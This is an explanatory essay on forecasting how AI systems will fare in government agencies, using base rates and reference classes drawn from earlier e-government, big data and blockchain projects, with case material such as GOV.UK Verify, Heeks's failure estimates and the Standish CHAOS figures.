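# Forecasting AI in public administration from the record of e-government, blockchain and big data

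## Base rates, reference classes and the three earlier waves

Public administration consists of the bodies that carry out what politicians decide, such as tax offices, benefit agencies, police forces and town halls. Since the late 1990s they have adopted new information technology in waves, periods when many agencies take up the same kind of technology. E-government, from the late 1990s, moved forms and services onto the internet. Big data, from about 2010, brought software that scores people, places and claims by patterns in old records. Blockchain, which lets several parties keep one shared record, followed from about 2016. Artificial intelligence is the current wave.

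A forecast of how a new AI system will fare in an agency can start from how many systems built on earlier technologies were abandoned, how many stayed in ordinary use, and how many wrongly deprived people of money or liberty. The share of similar past cases in which an outcome occurred is called a base rate, and forecasters use it as the starting probability for a new case. The set of past cases is called a reference class. If agencies had dropped 30 of 100 comparable systems within five years, the starting probability of their dropping the next one within five years would be 30%. Deciding which systems are comparable is hard, and so is finding reliable records of what became of them.

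### The inside view and the outside view

The method grew out of psychology. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, examined how experts make forecasts and where they go wrong. In one example, a publisher predicts the sales of a new novel. The publisher knows about this book (its author, style and plot) and about how novels usually sell. Kahneman and Tversky called knowledge of the single case "singular" and knowledge of how similar cases turned out "distributional", and they argued that people rely mainly on the singular kind even when they have little of it. An editor who says that only one manuscript in twenty has impressed him more will probably predict sales in the top 5%, as if his impression were a perfect guide to sales.

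A team that wants to know when it will finish a project usually lists the tasks, guesses how long each will take and adds up the guesses. This is the inside view, which relies on the project's own plan. Taking the outside view means looking at how long similar projects took. Kahneman and Tversky called these the "internal" and "external" approaches in 1977. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) uses the term "inside view" and attributes overly optimistic forecasts to it.

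Part of that optimism arises without wishful thinking. A building opens on time only if no delivery comes late, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, so the planner leaves each one out. Suppose there are ten possible mishaps, independent of one another, each with a 10% chance. The chance that none of them occurs is 0.9^10, about 35%, so something goes wrong in roughly two projects out of three. The outside view accounts for these delays without a list of possible mishaps, because the record of past buildings already includes them.

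Kahneman had met the problem himself in 1976, when he belonged to a team in Israel that was writing a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making. *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reproduces his account. After about a year, he had everyone write down how many months they still needed for a complete draft, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. He then asked a member who was an expert in curriculum development how other teams had fared from the same stage. The expert said, with some discomfort, that about 40% had given up and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He rated this team slightly below average. The team let the subject drop and finished some eight years later. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) adds that schools rarely used the curriculum.

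This is one anecdote, and the expert's figures came from memory, but it illustrates the problem in government well. The expert gave base rates for how often teams gave up and how long the remaining teams took, but not for whether schools would use the curriculum, which mattered most in the end. A forecaster who counted only whether teams finished would have scored this project as a success.

Flyvbjerg also describes an experiment in which new college students predicted how their marks would compare with their peers'. On average, one group expected to do better than 84% of their peers. A second group first had to state their own entrance scores and their peers' scores, and their average expectation was 20% lower, though still too high. So considering outside information reduces optimism. How close a base rate comes to the truth is a separate question, and Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977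 that nobody had yet evaluated their procedures systematically.

### The three steps of reference class forecasting

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, turned the outside view into a routine for large construction projects. He had a further reason to distrust plans. Besides honest optimism, he argued, managers who compete for funds deliberately understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project wins approval. Asking such a manager for a more careful plan would not help much. Looking at what past projects did gets round both the self-deception and the lying. Flyvbjerg set out three steps:

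1. Pick a reference class of past, similar projects. It has to be broad enough to support statistics and narrow enough that its members really resemble the new project.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible records.
3. Place the new project in that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

The *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018), written for the public inquiry into the city's late and over-budget tram line, gives 20 to 30 past projects as the usual minimum for a reference class. Past projects provide a distribution for a quantity such as cost, but only a single share, the base rate, for a yes-or-no outcome such as abandonment. A sample of 20 to 30 gives an imprecise estimate of that rate. If agencies abandoned 10 of 25 past systems, the observed rate is 40%, but the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 23% to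 59%. With 100 of 250 abandoned, the interval narrows to roughly 34% to 46%. These intervals account only for chance and assume that the systems are a fair sample, when in practice failures may be missing from the record.

The last step leaves room for judgment. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts from the assumption that a project will do no better and no worse than its predecessors, then allows adjustments. The Edinburgh method has the forecaster ask whether the new project is more or less risky than the class. This is sensible, but it can also bring back the inside view, since every team can list reasons why its project is special.

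Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for how far to adjust. Start at the class average and move towards the expert's own estimate only as far as experts can really predict such outcomes:

forecast = class average + r × (expert's estimate − class average)

Here r runs from 0 (experts do no better than chance) to 1 (they are always right). In their example, an expert expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, while books of its type sell 4,000 on average. Shown any two manuscripts, the expert would pick the better seller 80% of the time. Picking at random would give 50%, so r is roughly 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 0.6. The forecast is then 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. An expert who picked correctly only 55% of the time would have an r of 0.1 and should forecast 4,800. Similarly, where officials have a poor record of telling which government software will succeed, their enthusiasm for one system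 should hardly move the forecast from the base rate.

The British government adopted reference class forecasting for large transport projects in 2004, based on a study by Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi. Flyvbjerg is therefore an advocate of the method as well as the main writer explaining it, but its logic does not depend on his authority.

### One project, many classes

Past records give rates for groups of projects, not the probability for a particular project, which will happen only once. To estimate that probability, a forecaster has to assign the project to a group. The reference class problem is that every project fits many groups, and their rates differ.

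Kahneman and Tversky faced the problem of choosing a reference class in their example of a publisher forecasting a new novel's sales. The publisher could compare the novel with other books by the same author, books on the same topic or hardcover novels in general. The widest class gives the most reliable statistics but mixes very different books. The author's other books seem the natural comparison, but there are few of them, and the new one may sell far more or less than any of them.

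The choice of reference class can change a forecast considerably. In Flyvbjerg's transport figures, costs overran by an average of 44.7% for rail projects, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. A railway tunnel with a budget of £100 million should cost about £145 million if classed as a rail project and about £134 million if classed as a tunnel. The data don't show which estimate is right. The problem is worse for software. A city's program for spotting benefit fraud is a municipal IT project, a predictive system, a fraud-control measure and a purchase from an outside vendor, and each description implies a different set of past cases. A motivated forecaster therefore has some freedom to choose the class that gives the most welcome answer.

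One partial remedy is to forecast a different quantity. Kahneman and Tversky pointed out that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by total cost but much easier to compare by percentage overrun, because overruns reflect how realistic planners are, and planners make similar mistakes everywhere. Similarly, a tax website and a chatbot are hard to compare by how much money they will save, but easier to compare by whether the agency will still be using them in five years.

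They also suggested taking the distribution from related technologies. To predict England's share of the world market in a new kind of urban transport in the year 2000, they proposed looking at its shares across other advanced technologies and then asking how transport might differ. Forecasting AI from e-government, big data and blockchain follows the same approach. But Flyvbjerg thought the outside view most useful for projects that are new to an organisation but use well-known technology, and he conceded that the right class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar. An agency's first AI system is often both new to the agency and based on unfamiliar technology, so the choice of reference class for AI needs its own justification.

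### E-government, big data and blockchain

The OECD defines e-government as the use of information technology, particularly the internet, "as a tool to achieve better government". Governments began with websites and downloadable forms, and later let people complete whole transactions online, such as filing a tax return. They hoped for cheaper processing, less corruption, more trust, and services that people could use without understanding how ministries divide up their work; the OECD's *E-Government for Better Government* (2005) lists all of these. The report also describes the "initial enthusiasm" of the late 1990s, when member countries tended to treat putting things online as an end in itself.

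In October 1997 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, promised that within five years people would be able to do a quarter of their dealings with government by telephone, television or computer. The UK Government's *Modernising Government* (1999) extended the promise to all dealings by 2008, and the National Audit Office's *Government on the Web* records an interim target of 50% by 2005. Hansard's *Modernising Government* records a minister telling Parliament in March 2000 that the government would bring the 2008 deadline forward to 2005 and measure progress by the number of services online instead of by individual transactions. The new measure gave a service that almost nobody used the same weight as a busy one. In the United States, Clinton (1999), in *Memorandum on Electronic Government*, complained that a change of address could still take a paper form and weeks of processing, and told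 agencies to put the forms for the 500 most used services online by December 2000.

The big-data wave began around 2010, when agencies had years of computer records to work with. Its typical product is a predictive system built from past cases with known outcomes, such as audited tax returns. Software finds which features went together with errors or fraud, then scores each new return by how closely it resembles the bad ones. Officials use the scores to decide whom to audit, which streets to patrol or which families to visit. Agencies hoped to send scarce staff where they would find the most problems, and to step in before trouble grew. Such a score is itself a base rate. At best, a 70% risk means that about 70 in 100 past cases with similar features turned out badly. The reference class problem therefore applies to people as well as projects, because using other features would put the same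 person in another group, with another score. The past cases are also a skewed sample, since inspectors only know the truth about the returns they chose to check.

Blockchain came out of Bitcoin, the digital currency that started in 2009. Ordinarily one institution keeps a register and everyone else has to trust it. With a blockchain, many parties hold identical copies of the register and follow agreed rules for adding to it. They add entries in batches called blocks, and each block contains a short code calculated from the previous one. If someone alters an old entry, the codes stop matching from that point on, and comparison with the other copies reveals the change. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), written for the US standards agency NIST, explains that older blocks become harder to modify as new ones are added. To correct a mistake, users add a later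 entry that supersedes the earlier one, which stays visible.

Governments took notice of blockchain around 2016. In January of that year the British government published its Chief Scientific Adviser's report *Distributed Ledger Technology*, which suggested that shared ledgers could be used to collect taxes, pay benefits, issue passports and keep land registers. The report recommended city-level trials and predicted that governments would prefer "permissioned" ledgers, which only approved parties can write to, over Bitcoin's open model. It listed privacy, security, performance and scale as unsolved problems, but warned that governments that waited for perfect solutions would miss their chance. Less than three years later, Yaga and colleagues advised organisations to ask what blockchain could do for them instead of how to make their problems fit the technology.

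### What "AI in public administration" covers

The label "AI" is looser than "e-government", "blockchain" or "big data". The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* (2025) examines 200 government uses, including software that follows rules written by people, machine learning (which finds patterns in data) and generative AI (which produces text or images). It found that governments had long used rule-based software, used machine learning selectively and made limited use of generative AI.

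Five kinds of system, grouped by task, matter most. Staff assistants search, summarise and draft for officials. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) describes one called Parlex, a British tool that finds what members of parliament have said on a subject. Chatbots answer the public, as Askur does on Iceland's central government website. Document processing sorts and routes incoming paperwork. Risk scoring flags cases for review. Brazil's Alice system, for example, scans public purchases for signs of fraud and error, and auditors follow up. Agents carry out a task through several steps, such as opening an application, checking it against another register, writing to the applicant for a missing document and updating the file. A person may still question a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, whereas an agent might already have changed a record or sent a letter by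 mistake.

Risk scoring was part of the big-data wave before it was called AI, and counts of government AI can miss its older systems. Officials told the OECD that some long-running applications have become so commonplace that agencies no longer report them as AI. This probably happens in tax administration, where such tools go back furthest. The OECD (2025) also found that many AI initiatives remain pilots, meaning limited trials with few users or a fixed end date. An inventory of government AI may therefore include too many recent trials and too few long-running systems, and a base rate calculated from it would make AI look more short-lived than it is.

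## Deciding what counts as abandoned, lasting or harmful

A base rate has to count one defined outcome, and "failure" can mean several. Officials may stop using a system, miss the targets they set for it, overspend on it, or wrongly take money from people because of its results. Suppose agencies launched 100 systems, and 30 had closed five years later. Suppose also that 10 of the 70 systems still running and 5 of the 30 closed ones had wrongly cut people's benefits. The failure rate is 30% if it counts closures, 15% if it counts harm, and 40% if it counts either, since 5 of the harmful systems had also closed. A forecaster who used the 30% as the chance of harm would overestimate it by a factor of two.

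Whether a system survives and whether it harms people are separate questions. An agency may keep a fraud-scoring tool for a decade because it is cheap and fits the staff's routine, even though it keeps flagging innocent people. Another agency may drop a chatbot after six months without it having harmed anyone. Survival and harm can still affect each other, since a long-lived system has more time to do damage and a scandal may lead an agency to close it.

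### Coding a case

A system is abandoned when nobody develops or uses it any more, whether or not anyone announced the end. A system is lasting when an agency still uses it regularly a stated number of years after launch. Regular use means the system is part of the agency's ordinary work and the agency pays for it from its operating budget. A system is harmful when a court, official inquiry, auditor or sound study has found that it wrongly deprived people of money, benefits, liberty or rights.

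These definitions do not cover every case, and coders should not guess at the rest. A pilot that an agency extends year after year on project money is neither abandoned nor lasting, so it needs its own code. So does a system whose fate nobody can establish. For harm, three codes work better than two: someone investigated and found harm, someone investigated and found none, or nobody investigated. If coders record uninvestigated systems as harmless, the harm rate will be too low, especially where oversight is weak.

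### Three existing schemes

*Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (2003), a University of Manchester working paper by Richard Heeks, sorts projects in developing countries into three groups. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance* (2014) reproduces his definitions. In a total failure, the agency never implements the system or abandons it immediately. In a partial failure, the agency misses major goals, the system has significant undesirable outcomes, or both. In a success, most of the groups involved attain their major goals without significant undesirable outcomes. Heeks classed only 15% of projects as successes.

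The scheme usefully takes account of whether a system did any good. But its partial failures include both harmless disappointments and systems that hurt people. The result also depends on what the planners promised, so of two identical systems, the one that promised more is more likely to be classed as a failure. The label can also change with time, so every code needs a date. In *eGovernment Failure and Political Timescales* (2007), Heeks called the £12.4 billion computer programme of Britain's National Health Service a partial failure, since it had installed only 10% of the planned hospital administration systems and none of the clinical record systems. He added that people might judge it a success three, five or ten years later.

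The European Commission's Public Sector Tech Watch collects examples of AI, blockchain and other new technologies in European public bodies. The Commission launched it in September 2023, building on earlier collections dating back to December 2019. According to Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024), in *Public Sector Tech Watch*, researchers search news reports, academic papers and existing lists such as Amsterdam's register of algorithms, and public bodies and companies can submit their own cases. Each case gets one of five statuses: planned, in development, pilot, implemented, or not in use anymore. The collection then held 940 AI cases and 183 blockchain cases. A later report by Brizuela, Montino and colleagues (2024), *Adoption of AI, Blockchain and other emerging technologies*, counted 1,617 cases of all kinds up to June 2024.

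The five statuses record only what stage each case has reached. "Not in use anymore" covers a pilot that ran its course, a system replaced by a better one, and a system that officials dropped in embarrassment. Tech Watch assesses each case's value to the public, but most cases had no formal evaluation, so the team mainly recorded the benefits it expected. Tech Watch has no field for harm.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget has federal agencies list their AI uses every year. Its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines four stages. A use case is in pre-deployment while the agency is developing or buying it, a pilot while the agency runs it in a limited test, and deployed if it is "being actively authorized or utilized" to support the agency's work. It is retired if the agency reported it in the previous year's list and "its development and/or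 use has since been discontinued".

These details affect any base rate calculated from the inventories. A tool that staff are allowed to use but ignore counts as deployed, because authorisation is enough. The retired group mixes projects that agencies cancelled before launch with systems that they dropped after years of service, because "development and/or use" covers both. The definition also misses the shortest-lived systems, because a retired case must have been in the previous inventory. A pilot that starts in February and ends in September, between two year-end inventories, never appears.

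Agencies must report a retired use case once and may then leave it out, so a single year's file shows only one year of retirements. If 10% of use cases retire each year, and the risk stays the same as systems age, about 59% (0.9^5) remain after five years and about 41% have been abandoned. Testing whether the risk stays the same requires several years of files. Matching them is awkward because agencies may delete use cases' identifiers from the public version, though they must never reuse them. A missing entry doesn't prove that a case was retired, because agencies may also remove cases that no longer meet the criteria, withhold some from the public where the law allows, and report 20 common uses, such as transcribing meetings, collectively.

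Applying the three schemes to the same events gives these labels:

| What happens | Heeks | Tech Watch | OMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agency cancels a system before anyone uses it | Total failure | No status fits exactly | Retired, if listed the year before |
| A pilot meets its goals and ends on schedule | Success | Not in use anymore, or still "pilot" if nobody updates the entry | Retired, if listed the year before |
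| A system works well for ten years until a better one replaces it | Success | Not in use anymore | Retired |
| A system in daily use wrongly cuts people's benefits | Partial failure | Implemented | Deployed |

A high retirement rate could therefore be a sign of waste, or of agencies that test ideas and stop early enough. The harmful system in the last row looks healthy in both government lists.

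### Why quiet endings go missing

Agencies usually have a reason to announce a new system but seldom have one to announce that a system has lapsed, so a collection built from public sources will capture launches more reliably than closures. Brizuela and colleagues warn that Tech Watch is not a representative sample. The team leaves out cases with too little public information to classify, and it misses some countries' cases because of language barriers and some police and defence systems because of secrecy. It records each case's status at the time of discovery and rechecks older entries, but concedes that some will go out of date. The team labelled few blockchain cases "not in use anymore", although most were pilots. It explained that pilots that had ended were not necessarily still in use, but it had no information to tell whether they were.

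Collections also differ in which systems they include. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* draws mostly on systems past the pilot stage, partly because more public information exists about them and partly because governments are somewhat more likely to report them. By contrast, 58% of Tech Watch's nearly 1,500 AI cases were still in planning, development or piloting. A forecaster's estimate of how often pilots become working systems would therefore depend heavily on which collection they used.

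When some cases can't be traced, the abandonment rate is best reported as a range. Suppose a researcher looks up 100 pilots after five years, confirms that 40 are in use and 10 have ended, and finds nothing about the other 50. If the untraced pilots are all counted as still in use, the abandonment rate is 10%. If they are left out, it is 10 in 50, or 20%. If they are all counted as abandoned, it is 60%. The true rate is probably well above 20%, because services still in use are more likely than abandoned ones to leave traces, such as a web page or a renewed contract.

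Calling a random sample of the silent agencies would narrow the range more than further searching online. If 15 of 20 agencies said their pilots had ended, the estimate for all 100 would be 10 + 0.75 × 50, or about 48%. A forecaster can also save dated copies of the European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Public Sector Tech Watch latest dataset of selected cases* (2023), which is scheduled for monthly updates, and compare them for changes in status.

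### Systems too young to count

A system still running after two years may be abandoned before it reaches five. Statisticians use the term censoring for cases like this, where observation stops before the outcome is known. Counting young systems as survivors understates the abandonment rate, and the error is largest while a wave is still growing, because most of its systems are young.

In a hypothetical set of 100 systems, 50 are seven years old and 50 are exactly two years old. Agencies abandoned 10 of the older systems in their first two years and 10 more in the next three, and they have abandoned 5 of the younger systems so far. A plain count gives 25%, but this is not a five-year rate because half the systems have had only two years.

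Survival analysis includes each system for as long as it was observed. Agencies kept 85 of all 100 systems for at least two years. Only the 50 older systems were observed for longer, and 30 of the 40 still in use after two years were in use after five. The chance of lasting five years is therefore 0.85 × 0.75, or about 64%, which gives a five-year abandonment rate of about 36%. Using the older group alone is simpler and gives a rate of 20 in 50, or 40%, but it leaves out the other 50 systems.

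The 36% figure is based on the assumption that the younger systems will fare in years three to five as the older ones did. That is a big assumption for AI, because the older systems may be tax filters that follow written rules and the younger ones assistants that generate text. Harm takes even longer to enter the record, since someone has to notice it, complain and obtain a finding from a court or auditor, which may come after the system has closed.

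### GOV.UK Verify

Even with an excellent public record, the answer to a question can depend on its wording. The Government Digital Service (GDS), then part of the Cabinet Office, built GOV.UK Verify so that people could prove their identity online once and then log in to several British government services. A user chose an approved company, such as Experian or the Post Office, which checked the user's identity against sources such as passport, driving-licence and credit records, and then issued a login. The department running the service then had to find the same person in its own files.

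GDS began public trials in October 2014 and moved to full service in May 2016. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into Verify* (2019) compared the targets in its business cases with the results:

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 25 million by 2020 | 3.6 million by February 2019 |
| Government services connected | 46 by March 2018 | 17 by March 2018 |
| Sign-up attempts that succeeded | 90% | 48% in February 2019 |
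| Benefits, 2016-17 to 2019-20 | £873 million | £217 million, by GDS's revised estimate |

The auditors put spending at £154 million or more by September 2018 and could not reproduce even the lower estimate of benefits. Some of the shortfall in services had little to do with Verify itself. GDS reviewed the 46 services it had expected to use Verify and judged that 18 had not yet gone digital, 6 no longer operated and 14 no longer needed an online identity check. Departments were also free to keep other login systems, and 11 of the 19 services using Verify in February 2019 offered one.

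In July 2018 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which reviews major government projects, advised closing Verify as quickly as practicable. The obstacle to closure was that Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, relied on Verify. Yet only 38% of claimants could use Verify successfully, against a planned 90%. That October the Cabinet Office announced that public funding would stop in March 2020 and that private companies would take over.

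Verify stayed open for three years after that date. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login June 2023 update* (2023) reports that by the end the service had proved the identity of 10 million people and handled 18.6 million transactions across 27 services. A forecaster would have been wrong to treat the funding announcement as the end of Verify, or to rely on the 2019 trend, which pointed to 5.4 million users by April 2020 and did not indicate that the service would run for three more years.

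GOV.UK Verify has several possible end dates. Civil Service World's *Leader appointed and £4.1m allocated to retire GOV.UK Verify* gives 1 April 2022 for the end of sign-ups, but the Government Digital Service (GDS) wrote that Verify issued its last identity shortly before Christmas, apparently in 2022. Burghart (2023), a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament that the last service stopped using Verify on 30 March 2023. GDS's *This blog is no longer being updated* (2023) gives April 2023 as the closure date. If a question had asked whether Verify would close by 31 March 2023, the answer would have been yes based on the last use and no based on the official closure.

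GOV.UK Verify's function continued after Verify itself ended. GDS built a successor, GOV.UK One Login, and many of the services moved there. Others, including Universal Credit and personal tax accounts, had already switched to alternatives. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK One Login celebrating 50 services* (2024) reports a total above the 46 services once planned for Verify. The question "Will the government still run a shared online identity check at the end of 2024?" therefore resolves as yes, while "Will it still run Verify?" resolves as no. Verify counts as lasting if judged five years after its full launch, and as abandoned if judged at seven.

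Even the label "lasting" can be disputed for Verify, because departments were supposed to pay for it and mostly did not. The tax authority paid £6.7 million, while six other bodies left bills of about £2 million unpaid and central funds covered most of the cost. A coder who strictly applies the operating-budget test could call Verify an extended trial. It seems more sensible to count it as regular use and note the funding as a weakness, since people depended on it to reach services.

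Verify would be a partial failure under Heeks's scheme, though in 2017 the Infrastructure and Projects Authority had called it "an innovative technical success". The auditors described claimants who could not get through, farmers who struggled to register for payments, and extra costs for departments. They did not set out to measure whether anyone wrongly lost money, so the audit supports coding harm as "not investigated" rather than "harmless".

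### Writing a question that can be resolved

A forecasting question resolves when someone can settle it as yes or no from evidence that everyone accepted in advance. Verify is an easy case. Its closure had a named senior official and a £4.1 million budget, and the update log on the official page *About GOV.UK Verify* covers departing services, the closure and the deletion of accounts. A town's chatbot trial will rarely leave such a trail, so the question has to do more of the work. It should fix five things:

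1. The system. Name the product, the agency and the users, and decide whether the question is about the product or the function it serves.
2. The outcome. Choose one event that an outsider could observe, such as the last service leaving or the public losing access. Ask about harm separately, and name the bodies whose findings count.
3. The date. Give the closing day, and say what starts the clock. Verify was a year and a half older counted from its public trials than from its full launch.
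4. The source. Name the page or register that will settle the answer, and a fallback such as a written reply from the agency. If both are silent, record the outcome as unknown.
5. Replacements. Decide whether a renamed, merged or rebuilt system counts as the same one. A workable test is whether users' existing accounts and records carry over. Verify fails it, since GDS deleted all the accounts.

For a city that launches a benefits chatbot on 1 December 2026, the question could read: "Will the public be able to use this chatbot on the city's website on 1 December 2031? The answer comes from the site or, if the site doesn't settle it, from the city's written reply. A new version counts as the same chatbot only if it comes from the same supplier."

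## E-government projects: what failed and what became routine

Most published failure rates for e-government go back to a single estimate by Richard Heeks, who put the shares in developing countries at about 35% total failures, 50% partial failures and 15% successes. Later writers usually credit the working paper he completed in February 2003, but its abstract states only that most such projects fail totally or partially. The percentages appear on his project website, which a blog reposted as *Success and Failure in eGovernment Projects* (2011). The site introduces them with "it is estimated that" and doesn't give the number of projects behind them. It also offered more than thirty commissioned case studies, each classed by outcome, but did not present the percentages as a count of those cases.

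An article from the same period gives a better idea of the evidence he had. Heeks (2003), in *eGovernment in Africa*, called the lack of evidence the greatest barrier to any estimate and complained that even aid donors rarely seemed to produce reports. He could find only a few studies that covered several projects:

- World Bank-funded computer projects in African governments: almost all partial failures, often because a system worked at first and then lapsed.
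- Health information systems in South Africa: widespread partial failure.
- Personnel record systems in three African governments: all three partial failures.
- His own survey of 11 African e-government projects: two total failures, nine partial failures and no successes.

Eleven projects are too few to give reliable percentages. If the true success rate were 15%, a sample of 11 would contain no successes about one time in six (0.85^11 = 0.17), so the survey is compatible with a rate of 15%, but also with 5%. The two total failures make up 18% of the sample, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 48%. Heeks conceded that the evidence base was not strong, though he thought it all pointed towards high failure rates. The 35–50–15 split is best treated as an informed expert's rounded judgement, which may be roughly right but has no calculable margin of error.

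On Heeks's figures, the share of e-government projects that agencies abandoned could lie anywhere between 35% and 85%, because he counts some abandoned projects as partial failures. For example, South Africa's central government put touch-screen kiosks in remote villages in North-West Province. People welcomed them at first, but the kiosks had little local or updated content, people stopped using them, and they were gone in less than a year. Heeks puts them in the same group as an accounting and personnel system at Ghana's Volta River Authority, which finance managers liked but some junior staff resented and older workers avoided.

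### How the estimate turned into a statistic

In November 2004 Robert Schware, a World Bank informatics specialist, repeated Heeks's three percentages almost word for word in a speech in Bangalore. Rediff's *85% e-gov plans have failed* (2004) reported them as the World Bank's own estimate. Schware had co-written the 1992 study of World Bank projects that Heeks cited, so Heeks's view already drew partly on the Bank's experience. Governance Now, an Indian magazine, later attributed the figures to "a World Bank study" and omitted that they applied only to developing countries.

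Another version in The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics, states as fact that 30% of digital government projects are total failures, 50–60% are partial failures and fewer than 20% succeed, without limiting this to the developing world. It also attributes partial failure to budget overruns and missed deadlines, whereas Heeks meant that projects missed major goals or had serious side effects. Tiago Peixoto, a governance specialist at the World Bank, cites the Bank's *Digital Dividends* report for the "fewer than 20 percent" figure. Some later writers were more careful. *Evaluation of Outcomes/Impacts on Good Governance*, published eleven years after the working paper, still says that Heeks "estimates" the shares.

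The United Nations' *World Public Sector Report 2003* (2003) is the source of a second well-known figure, a failure rate of around 60–80% in developing countries, with the higher rates typical of Africa. It attributes the figure to "some analysts", but its endnotes list two papers, both by Heeks, so the UN figure is not independent support for his. For industrialised countries, the report gives a failure rate of about 60% from the consultancy Gartner. The endnote cites a conference news item about initiatives that "fail or fall short of expectations", a much larger group than failures alone.

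The report acknowledged how little anyone knew, explaining that governments tend to restrict data on politically sensitive failures and that failed projects mostly go undocumented, while published case studies favour successes. That bias would lead the case studies to understate the failure rate. A collection of cases that researchers assemble to explain failure would have the opposite bias.

### The Standish Group's figures

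The UN report also cited the Standish Group, an American research firm that has published its CHAOS reports on software projects since 1994. Standish classifies projects as successful, challenged (finished, but late, over budget or short of features) or failed (cancelled). It counted 28% of American projects in 2000, in business and government combined, as successful and 23% as failed, figures the UN took from an OECD policy brief. The rates had changed little by 2011 to 2015, when Dominguez, writing for the website Project Smart, lists success rates between 27% and 31% and failure rates between 17% and 22%.

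The main objection to these figures is that they define success relative to the forecast. A project succeeds if it costs no more than forecast, takes no longer and delivers at least the promised features, so the result depends on the forecast as much as on the project. If an agency makes unbiased forecasts, and half its projects come in slightly over budget and half slightly under, at most 50% can count as successful. If each project also has an even chance of missing its forecasts for time and features, and the three outcomes are independent, the success rate drops to 12.5%. An agency that doubles every estimate could score close to 100% with the same staff and software.

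Eveleens and Verhoef (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of the Chaos Report Figures*, applied Standish's definitions to 5,457 forecasts for 1,211 real projects worth hundreds of millions of euros. The resulting figures did not reflect what had happened in those projects. Eveleens and Verhoef concluded that Standish's averages are meaningless because they combine forecasts with unknown biases, and that managers who steer by such definitions learn to forecast badly. Jørgensen and Moløkken, in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns*, questioned an earlier Standish figure, an average cost overrun of 189% in 1994. Later surveys, including Standish's own, found much smaller overruns, so either software companies had become far better at estimating within ten years or the first figure was wrong. They also doubted the figure because Standish had asked executives to share failure stories.

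People nevertheless keep using Standish's numbers in place of government data. After the American health insurance website HealthCare.gov broke down at its launch in October 2013, the magazine Computerworld published Standish figures on 3,555 projects from 2003 to 2012 with labour costs of at least $10 million. Only 6.4% had succeeded, and 41.4% had been abandoned or restarted from scratch. Computerworld described the sample as large development projects, but commentators soon quoted the result as the record of large federal projects.

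The share of cancelled projects is the most useful part of the Standish data, because a project counts as cancelled however generous its budget was. Standish's selection of projects is still a problem, as is its mixing of companies with public agencies.

### Lists that include the successes

A better count would start from a complete list of projects, made before their outcomes are known. Britain's Government Major Projects Portfolio, which contains the largest and riskiest central government projects, comes close. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority, which advised closing GOV.UK Verify, rated these projects every year. Its 2022–23 report covered 244 projects. It rated about one in ten red (success appeared unachievable), roughly three-quarters amber (success looked feasible but significant problems existed) and about one in ten green.

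The ratings are forecasts, and an amber project may still work, so the small share of green ratings is not a success rate of 10%, although newspapers often treat it as one. The portfolio also includes railways, warships and hospitals, so the overall split is weak evidence about software. To get a base rate for digital projects, a researcher would have to take those on one year's list, say 2013, and find out what became of each, including the ones that got no press coverage.

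The United States has plenty of material on failed projects but less on how often projects fail. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, added the management of IT purchases and operations to its high-risk list in 2015. Its reports describe expensive failures, such as a logistics system that the Air Force cancelled in 2012 after spending about $1 billion. These cases are not enough to calculate a failure rate, which also requires a count of the successes.

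By Standish's count, about one in five software projects were cancelled, and Heeks estimated that about one in three e-government projects in developing countries never came into use or were abandoned at once. Both figures are rough starting points and don't deserve much confidence. The success rates of 15% to 30% deserve less, because they depend on what planners promised, and they should not be used to estimate how many systems last.

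### The services that people came to use

Demand looked weak in 2003 as well. According to the United Nations report, online services generally had trouble reaching more than 20% of people with internet access. The report cited an American survey from September 2001 in which 77% of those who used government websites had looked for tourist and recreational information, 63% had downloaded forms, 16% had filed taxes and 2% had paid a fine. In France, 5% of visitors to public websites went there to pay tax. A forecaster who projected these numbers forward would have expected government websites to mainly provide information.

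Electronic tax filing became routine in the United States. The Internal Revenue Service began it in 1986 as a trial with five tax preparers in three cities, who sent in 25,000 returns, and opened it to the whole country in 1990. Americans filed about 30% of individual returns electronically in 2001 and a little over half in 2005, 19 years after the trial and 15 after the national launch. The share has since passed 90%.

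The survey's 16% and the tax agency's 30% for the same year are consistent, because paid preparers filed most electronic returns and their clients had no reason to visit a government website. Surveys that ask citizens what they do online can therefore miss much of a system's use.

In Estonia, people took up some online services much faster than others. The country introduced online income tax returns in 2000, and by about 2004 most people who filed a return did so online. The tax authority let them log in through their bank, filled in much of the form in advance and paid refunds sooner. Online voting started in 2005 with 1.9% of voters and reached 24% at the parliamentary election of 2011, 44% in 2019 and 51% in 2023. Both services were available to the same population, with the same identity cards and much the same internet access.

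| Service | Start | First majority | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income tax returns, Estonia | 2000 | About 2004 | About 4 |
| Self-assessment tax returns, UK | 2000 | Returns due January 2009 | 8 to 9 |
| Income tax returns, US | 1990 (trial in 1986) | 2005 | 15 (19 from the trial) |
| Online votes, Estonia | 2005 | 2023 | 17 |

All four services succeeded, so the table can't show how likely success is, but it does show that the time success takes varies widely. After five years of online voting in Estonia, for example, about one voter in six used it.

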